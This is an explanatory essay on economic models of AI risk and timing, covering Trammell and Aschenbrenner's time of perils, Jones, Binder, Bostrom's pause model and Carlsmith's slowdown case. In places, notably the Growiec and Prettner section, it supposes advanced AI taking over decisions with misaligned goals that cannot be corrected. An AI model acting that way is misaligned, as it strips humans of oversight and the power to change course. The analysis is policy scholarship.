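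The paper's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent, *γ* is 1.5, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. The authors chose the other values so that the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is then about 65 percent. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

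With these numbers, the time of perils is long. In the simulation's long run, the hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Cumulative risk from today is about 0.43, of which only about 0.03 arises before the peak. The hazard falls faster if safety comes from independent safeguards that must all fail for a catastrophe to happen. With the same growth rate and *γ*, it then eventually falls by 1 percent a year.

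Progress that never stops can also be too slow. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, survival under the simulation's parameter values requires a power above 5. A society whose technology grew with the fourth power of time would keep getting richer and safer, but its cumulative risk would still be infinite.

The policy that produces this safety is severe. With the simulation's values, the share of possible consumption that people enjoy eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year. After two centuries at that rate, the share would be about 9 percent of its starting level, although consumption would still grow by 0.8 percent a year. Under some other hazard functions, the best policy stops consumption growth altogether. The model therefore supports rapid invention combined with increasingly strict limits on the use of inventions.

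### When progress itself is dangerous

Building a new technology may be more dangerous than having it. To cover this transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress:

*h* = *h*₀*A*^*α* *Ȧ*^*ζ* *x*^*β*.

The exponent *ζ* (zeta) determines how the speed of progress affects risk. Faster progress raises the hazard per year but shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If policy stays the same, the risk from a given range of technology is therefore proportional to *Ȧ*^(*ζ* − 1).

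If *ζ* is 1, the two effects cancel and speed doesn't change the total risk from a given set of advances, as in Jones's Russian roulette model. If *ζ* is above 1, speed raises the total risk. At *ζ* = 2, for example, doubling the speed doubles it. This might happen if developers could learn from each experiment before starting the next but skipped those lessons in a race. If *ζ* is between 0 and 1, running several experiments at once is safer than running them one after another, so speed lowers the total risk.

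A good policy response strengthens the case for speed. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), which is 5 when *β* is 2 and *γ* is 1.5. This happens because faster progress raises the current danger, which prompts the planner to spend more on safety, and that spending protects against all the experiments under way at the time.

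This assumption is reasonable for some protections and wrong for others. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens can reduce the danger from many laboratories at once, but every laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to shared protection. They conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous and that policy can change it. The threshold remains 1 until the planner starts to spend on safety.

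Stopping completely is the safest course only if there is no state risk. When there is state risk and haste is also dangerous, the growth rate that minimises risk is finite but above zero, according to the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article.

A simplified calculation shows how much this result leaves open. Let *q* be the speed of progress as a multiple of today's, and suppose the yearly hazard is *a* + *bq*², where *a* is state risk and *b* is the transition hazard at today's speed. Progress that now takes a year would take 1/*q* years and carry a risk of about *a*/*q* + *bq*. The safest speed is *q* = √(*a*/*b*). The table assumes a state risk of 0.1 percent a year.

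| Transition hazard at today's speed | Safest speed, relative to today | Risk per unit of progress at today's speed | Risk per unit of progress at the safest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% a year | 2 times | 0.125% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% a year | 1 times | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.4% a year | 0.5 times | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2.5% a year | 0.2 times | 2.6% | 1.0% |

The safest speed is positive in every row, but in the last row it is a fifth of today's. So someone can accept the theorem and still want to slow down a great deal. To decide whether progress is now too fast or too slow, people need estimates of both kinds of risk and of how strongly haste increases the danger, which the theorem doesn't provide.

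### From technology in general to AI

The result about state risk applies when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which this condition fails. Suppose the hazard is

*h* = *Ax*, with *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2).

Here *x* represents policies and tools that make the world safer over time, at a pace that does not depend on *A*. If technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*, the hazard is (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2), and cumulative risk is finite only if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2, which leaves a survival chance of about 13.5 percent. Accelerating technology to *k* = 1.5 makes cumulative risk infinite and reduces the chance of survival to zero.

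Frontier AI could fit this counterexample. AI systems may become more capable as fast as companies can buy chips and train models, while lawmaking, treaty negotiation and public understanding don't speed up to match. If research on controlling AI also needs time more than money or computing power, faster AI development would leave less protection in place at each level of capability. But advanced AI might speed up safety research, medicine and defensive technology as much as the dangers, which would be closer to the balanced acceleration that the model assumes.

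According to the paper's appendix, bringing a risky technology forward does not necessarily lower cumulative risk if the technologies that protect against it do not also come sooner. A policy that slows frontier AI but not vaccines, sensors and other protections also differs from the general slowdown that the paper warns against. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a few years of steering research towards safer technologies could be quite valuable.

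Steering has its own dangers, since everything else keeps changing when one technology is stopped. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delays to nuclear plants led to more coal burning, which the movement had not campaigned for. A slowdown in AI could similarly delay protections that depend on AI, or push development towards less careful companies.

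The assumption about policy is at least as demanding, because it relies on a planner who weighs everyone's interests, while real governments and companies compete. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about Aschenbrenner's draft, objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that getting richer does not remove this fear. If so, countries would spend their added wealth on weapons or a faster AI race as readily as on safety.

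An estimate in the paper's appendix suggests that policy is already falling short. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, less than a thousandth of the world's expected consumption in that time, would cut the decade's risk of catastrophe from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer from this that *β* may be above 86, which would make safety very responsive to small sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this argument as a reason for caution about their own assumption. But they maintain that a slowdown lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

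A government's failure to respond to AI might not have to last long to do serious harm. In the model, a government that responds late still benefits, because most of the risk is spread over centuries. If the danger from superintelligence is concentrated in a few years around its first deployment, good policy ten years later would come too late.

The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises a different doubt, that speeding through the danger may not work if AI makes the peak of the risk curve high enough. A high peak does not by itself undermine the argument, because if the peak is a state risk, a higher one is a stronger reason to pass it quickly. The objection succeeds if going faster raises the peak, which happens when *ζ* is above 1 and policy does not respond.

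In the simulation, a leap of ten years lowers cumulative risk by only about 1.1 percentage points. If society achieved that leap by building advanced AI sooner, and the hurry raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, the leap would do more harm than good.

### Models in which stopping can be best

The economist Charles Jones starts from a similar observation about wealth but reaches a more cautious conclusion. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he showed that the value people place on life may rise faster than their consumption. As a society gets richer, it may therefore prefer safety to further growth, and the best growth rate may be well below what is possible.

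Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this reasoning to AI. In his simplest model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to use it. An extra year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) < *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts *v*(*c*) at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. With *g* at 10 percent and *δ* at 1 percent, society should keep using the AI until *v*(*c*) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*.

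| *γ* | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values *γ* has. Jones stresses that these yearly risks are only illustrative. The more durable finding is that when *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to wellbeing and justifies little risk of extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Longer lives and a lower chance of extinction are both measured in years of life, so the gain from longer lives does not shrink as people get richer.

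A *γ* above 1 thus supports caution in Jones's model and makes long-run survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The models differ mainly in what happens when progress stops. In Jones's model, a society without advanced AI is perfectly safe, so stopping is the way to stay safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the existing dangers continue, and society can spend on protection while technology advances.

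Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for prosperity, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which speed gives humanity the best chance of survival. If survival were the only aim in Jones's model, society would never switch the AI on.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the case for a complete stop is fragile because it depends on *ζ* being exactly 1. If *ζ* is higher, very slow progress carries almost no risk per advance, so a planner who also values consumption would rather move very slowly than stop. This is an argument against a permanent halt, but it is compatible with a long slowdown.

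Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, question whether anyone would be able to respond to rising danger after advanced AI takes over important decisions. Such a takeover need not be hostile, since people might hand over decisions to save money or keep up with competitors. Growiec and Prettner combine four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (*p*₃), and that an initially aligned system cannot correct its goals later (*p*₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

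*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent.

The last probability is directly relevant to the Kuznets curve. In one of their scenarios, rapid growth has side effects such as pollution, new weapons or the loss of human purpose, and the hazard rises with consumption. People who controlled their own economy would notice the danger and spend more on safety. An AI whose goals became fixed before anyone recognised the danger might not. With no spending on safety, the hazard keeps rising as the economy grows, so extinction eventually becomes certain and faster growth only brings it forward.

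Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of such outcomes. If the planner cannot reduce it to zero, refusing to build transformative AI may be the better choice. Like Jones, however, they compare AI with a safe alternative. Their world without an AI takeover grows by 1.75 percent a year and carries no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this kind of comparison. There is less reason to refuse AI if the world without it is dangerous, but also less reason to hurry if AI could leave people unable to change course.

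### How advocates of faster AI use the argument

Writers who favour faster AI development have treated the paper as support for their position. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please! in January 2025, the policy writer James Pethokoukis explains that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. He concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", though the article also reports Jones's more cautious findings.

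The example with ten steps assumes that danger builds up over the time between steps. If the danger comes from the steps themselves and *ζ* is 1, ten steps carry the same total risk whether they take five years or 20. If haste leads developers to skip tests, the faster schedule is more dangerous. Aschenbrenner's views on AI are also more complicated than the headline suggests. According to Pethokoukis, the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) warns that racing through a sudden acceleration in AI under international competition would create extreme risks.

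The article in 2PM draws a broader lesson for business and government, arguing that a pause only increases the time people are exposed to danger and that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. But according to the December 2025 passage it quotes, the safest speed can be below the present one whenever transition risk is large and haste makes it worse. The article also applies the result about permanent stagnation to pauses in general, although a temporary pause adds only a finite amount of risk.

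If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, as the paper assumes, a ten-year halt to all technological progress would add 1 percentage point to cumulative risk. If building superintelligence would otherwise carry a 10 percent risk, the halt would have to lower that to about 9.1 percent to leave total risk unchanged. A pause limited to frontier AI could add less risk, because protective technologies other than AI would continue to improve, or more, if those technologies depended heavily on AI.

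Trammell and Aschenbrenner also reject the use of their paper against regulation. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They write that nothing in their paper supports the view that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, and they mention the investor Marc Andreessen, whose reaction to proposals for heavy AI regulation might suggest this view. They advise favouring safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general technological progress.

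## The case for a short delay

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology as a whole should advance. A narrower question is when to take a single dangerous step, such as deploying superintelligence. Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021. Bostrom cites it as a forerunner of the 2026 paper that makes the main case for a short delay.

### When to stop waiting

In Binder's model, humanity faces a background hazard *h* for as long as it waits to deploy a superintelligent system. It can deploy the system at any time *t*, and *P(t)* is the chance that the system is aligned. An aligned system secures humanity's future, and a misaligned one causes extinction. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

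To succeed at time *t*, humanity must survive until then and the deployment must go well. The overall chance of success is therefore

*W(t)* = *S(t)* × *P(t)*,

where *S(t)* is, as before, the chance of surviving to time *t*. Waiting lowers *S* and, if safety research is making progress, raises *P*. The rate of change is

*W*′ = *S*(*P*′ − *hP*),

which is positive as long as *P*′/*P* is greater than *h*. So humanity should wait while the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success exceeds the background hazard. If another year of work would raise that chance from 80 to 82 percent, the proportional gain is 2.5 percent, and waiting is worthwhile unless the background hazard is higher than that.

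Now suppose that the background hazard is constant and that the deployment risk, *D* = 1 − *P*, falls at a constant rate *s*. Then *P*′ = *sD*, and the condition for waiting, *sD*/(1 − *D*) > *h*, simplifies to

*D* > *h*/(*h* + *s*).

Humanity should deploy once the deployment risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *s*), where *h* is the yearly background risk of extinction and *s* is the yearly rate at which the deployment risk falls. If *h* is 0.1 percent and *s* is 10 percent, this threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. A deployment risk that starts at 20 percent takes about 30 years to fall that far. Waiting that long raises the overall chance of success from 80 to about 96 percent, after allowing for the risk of extinction in the meantime.

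The table gives the deployment risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Background hazard per year | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 2.5% | 71% | 20% | 4.8% |

Slow safety progress justifies deploying at a higher risk, because waiting then reduces the risk by less. In this model, waiting forever is never right if the background hazard stays above some minimum, since that hazard would eventually kill everyone. The rule depends only on the current rate of progress, so if safety research stalled for five years before a breakthrough, someone following it blindly might deploy during the stall.

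Binder concluded that people who care mainly about their own survival may accept more risk from AI than is best for humanity. For example, a government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own background hazard at 1 percent a year. It would then deploy AI at a risk of about 9 percent, nine times the level that is best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique could even increase the danger if it lowered the risk to a level that government would accept but that was still too high for everyone else.

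The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the same trade-off to argue for a longer slowdown. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, Binder's rule often calls for decades of delay. It calls for a short delay only if the losses from waiting are much greater.

### Counting individual deaths

In his February 2026 paper, Bostrom attributes more harm to delay by counting the deaths of individuals instead of the extinction of humanity. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases of old age that a superintelligent system might learn to cure. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he had already observed in his 2014 book that this view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

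Several critics of AI development, including Hunt and Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die, so he prefers to compare the decision to heart surgery.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 more years to live, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With it, people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy as long as

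(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good. Someone who saw no value in living longer and expected no improvement in quality of life would have no reason to accept any risk.

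### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom's basic timing model has the same structure as Binder's, but the background hazard is now the yearly chance that a person alive today will die. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If *m*₀ is the death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after it, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

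(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this is about 19 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent therefore justifies a wait of only eight months. Bostrom gives these waiting times for other cases:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
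| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years in the cell for a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress. A commenter on the forum version noticed that the formula gives 31.4.)

Fast progress keeps the wait short because the work is soon finished, and very slow progress often makes waiting pointless. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

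These figures overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day gives about 62 million, or 0.8 percent of the people now alive. Most people face a low risk of death today and a much higher one decades from now. The present death rate is therefore the relevant one for a delay of a few years, and using it lowers the launch threshold in the example from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The best wait then grows from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population will age during the wait.

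### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom then drops the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Discounting lowers the threshold this much because the case for accepting extreme risks depends on centuries of life in the distant future.

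The threshold rises again if life after the launch is better, reaching 72 percent if it is twice as good. However, even an infinitely good life would not always justify launching at once, because waiting improves the chance of getting it. With discounting at 3 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, people should still wait if the risk is above 34 percent.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He models this with a utility function in which each extra year of life adds less than the one before, and takes the strength of the effect from studies in health economics. The table adds these changes one at a time.

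| Version of the model | 20% risk, 10% yearly cut | 50% risk, 10% yearly cut | 50% risk, 1% yearly cut | 80% risk, 1% yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none | 27.1 years |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

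Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic pattern. That is fair for the cases with 10 percent progress, but when progress is slow, the wait for a 50 percent risk ranges from nothing to 29 years. Even with discounting and a life twice as good, using the actual death rate also lengthens the wait for a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress from 6.7 to about 11 years.

With risk aversion included, the risk remaining at launch is large. At 10 percent progress, people who start with a risk of 50 percent or more should launch once the risk falls to about 21 percent. Under Binder's rule, they would wait until it was about 1 percent.

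### Fast to the capability, then a pause

The model so far allows a launch at any time and assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's fuller version separates the period before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go faster during the pause, because researchers can then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, so progress later slows.

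In one typical schedule, safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year before the capability arrives. The rate jumps to 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then drops to 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause roughly halve the risk, and the next five years cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. Using this schedule and accounting for discounting, better lives and risk aversion, Bostrom finds the following best pauses, where the starting risk is the risk today, before any of this work.

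| When the capability arrives | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

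The best pause in Bostrom's model is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes that safety progress slows down. These lengths therefore largely reflect the assumed schedule, which he offers as an illustration and does not derive from data. If rapid safety progress lasted five years instead of one, the best pause would often be longer.

The schedule also explains why Bostrom favours speed before the pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If research is much more productive once the system exists, there is reason to build it quickly. Suppose the capability would arrive in ten years by default and the starting risk is 50 percent. If people could choose the timing, the best course in the model would be to build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is still 8.7 years earlier than the default launch with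 no pause.

In the example, this haste raises the extinction risk at launch to about 26 percent, compared with about 16 percent if people let the ten years pass and then paused for 1.3 years. Under the model, the extra 10 percentage points are worth accepting because fewer of today's people die before the launch. With a starting risk of 80 percent and a capability five years away, the best course is to launch without hurrying, 2.2 years after the capability arrives.

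The best pause also depends on the death rate. If new weapons or a major war doubled that rate around the time the capability arrived, the best pause for a 20 percent risk in the table's first row would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Medical progress would lengthen the pause. If people already died as rarely as Bostrom expects them to after a launch, the best pause for an 80 percent risk would grow from 6.3 to 18 years, or to 34 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

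Finally, Bostrom drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. Decision-makers begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, and run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because people launch sooner after good results. The best plan is a rule about which results justify a launch, rather than a fixed date. Bostrom notes that the rule helps only if decision-makers will act on bad results.

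### Future generations

Bostrom leaves out the interests of future generations and the loss from existential risk beyond the deaths of people now alive, both of which are central to the time of perils hypothesis. He leaves them for possible future work and acknowledges that an overall judgement would have to include them. He also excludes more speculative matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays can be best for humanity's long-run future if they reduce existential risk.

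Many readers objected that the result follows almost entirely from this choice. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if only people now alive matter, and only AI can save them from death, then they should obviously gamble nearly everything on it. The same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in risking human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. The commenter added that the paper often drops its qualifications, for instance by stating flatly that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

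In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The bold claim here would be that people should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about humanity's future for later.

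Bostrom replied on the forum that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct as a complete account of ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can make progress by studying one part at a time. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction.

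Another commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. This makes the result look more sensitive to concern for the future than it is, because the commenter calculated the longest wait such people would accept, not the wait they would most prefer. The longer wait reduces each person's life expectancy by about 112 years and lowers the risk of extinction from 19 to 6 percent. To prefer it to the eight-month wait, people would have to value humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as about 900 years of their own lives.

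A smaller concern for humanity's survival lengthens the best wait by less. If people valued that survival as much as 140 years of their own lives, a tenth of the 1,400-year lifespan that Bostrom expects, the best wait would be about 17 months. If they valued it as much as the full 1,400 years, the best wait would be about seven years. Binder's rule, which counts only humanity's survival, gives about 30 years for the same case. The critics are therefore right that the choice between a short delay and a long one depends on the moral premise, but a slight concern for posterity would not justify decades of waiting.

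### Killing 97 percent to save the rest

One can also accept the focus on living people but object to the arithmetic. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A commenter pointed out that, on that reading, the first calculation would justify killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this appalling, yet the gamble Bostrom analyses seems worse, because if it fails, no one survives to have children or rebuild.

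Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to 97 percent, not that such risks are acceptable. His later models add other considerations. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

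The commenter replied that the same problem affects the later models at lower levels of risk. With a 50 percent starting risk and 5 percent progress, for example, the basic timing model favours launching at a 32 percent risk, which has the same effect on life expectancy as killing 32 percent of people for certain. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is of limited help here, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. His point about life expectancy is sound, but it means that a favourable result in the model does not make launching morally permissible.

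### Who decides for the patient?

People alive today also have conflicting interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so if only length of life matters, they gain nothing from launching early. At 10 percent progress, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year would gain from a launch at any risk below about 32 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. The best delay would be longer if about 70 years made a full life and further years added little, but Bostrom rejects that view.

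In the surgery analogy, the patient bears the risk and makes the choice, but a developer who launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused. Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström predicts that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

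Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options, and that people can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open whether anyone may act on it without the agreement of the people at risk. Many of them care about things the model omits, such as seeing their children grow up or living in a world they understand.

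Other commenters thought the model defined the alternatives too narrowly. It treats a failed launch as death, although a badly aligned system, or one that served only a few powerful people, might leave others in lasting servitude. It also assumes that everyone gets the longer life, and it leaves out the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence or that future doctors will revive people whose bodies or brains were preserved after death. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses preservation. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which is another reason to pause late.

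### Carrying out the pause

Even a pause of the ideal length could go wrong. Bostrom warns that it might come too early, move development to less careful companies or countries, or exempt military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterward. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A forum commenter objected that many of these scenarios are failed pauses, and that a successful one would cover chips and algorithms and last until people agreed it was safe to continue. But anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider the chance that it will fail.

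Another commenter worried that a pause would never end, because each generation would run the same calculation and decide to wait a few more years. In Bostrom's basic model, the remaining wait gets shorter each year because the risk falls while the threshold for launching stays the same. Bostrom sees a more realistic danger in politics, where the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

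Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer the least likely to cause these problems. The leader uses its advantage to take extra precautions, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, too short for the 1.3-year pause that often comes out best in his model. Competition makes even a short pause difficult. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when a decision is highly uncertain. The United States and China are nevertheless accelerating, though both acknowledge that misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a model in which each side fears that the other will move first.

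A pause of more than a few months would probably need an agreement between rivals. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

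## The case for a longer slowdown

Bostrom's argument for a short pause counts only people alive today. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also gives much weight to future generations. In a 2026 essay, he concludes that an ideally coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least several years. He reasons that making AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic cases humanity will die or lose control of its future unless developers slow down. He writes that people who accept this but reject any serious slowdown are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases.

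### What a year of delay has to achieve

Carlsmith weighs the benefit of waiting against two risks in the meantime, individual death and existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The average person's chance of dying each year is about 0.75 percent, well below the 2.5 percent that Bostrom assumes. For existential risk over a century without AI, Carlsmith rounds Ord's estimate of about 6 percent up to 10 percent, or about 0.1 percent a year.

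Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers completely, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The required cut is about 0.1 points for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and about 0.75 for someone who cares only about the lives of people now alive.

If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile for nearly 30 years for humanity's sake (the looser test) and for about ten years for the sake of people now alive (the stricter test). Binder's and Bostrom's models give similar results. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to justify waiting by the looser test but not by the stricter one.

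In Carlsmith's judgement, researchers could easily achieve cuts of the required size for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Waiting may also do less harm than the simple test implies, because weaker AI tools might reduce disease and other dangers during the slowdown, and the first years after safe superintelligence arrives might still be dangerous in other ways.

Carlsmith's biggest doubt about the idealised case is that background risk may rise during the wait. AI systems that already exist, or that developers build during a partial slowdown, could help more people make biological weapons, and defences might not keep up. If background risk rose to 1 percent a year, waiting for humanity's sake in the example above would be worthwhile for only about seven years instead of nearly 30. He notes that this possibility is also a reason to pause earlier, before such abilities spread.

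When Carlsmith turns to real governments, his main worry is who would gain power. Within one country, a regulator can approve or block AI systems without building any, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft made by others. No neutral body can do this between rival countries. Governments might therefore merge AI development into a single international project, or one country might gain overwhelming military strength and impose limits on the rest. Democracies that slow down might also give up a lead to authoritarian states. But an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government dominant, and a slowdown would allow time to build checks and balances. Carlsmith leaves open whether a slowdown would reduce these risks overall.

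### From an open letter to a global ban

Proposed slowdowns range from a few weeks to several decades, in large part because their supporters disagree about how quickly extra time would make AI safer.

The most modest request came from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown.

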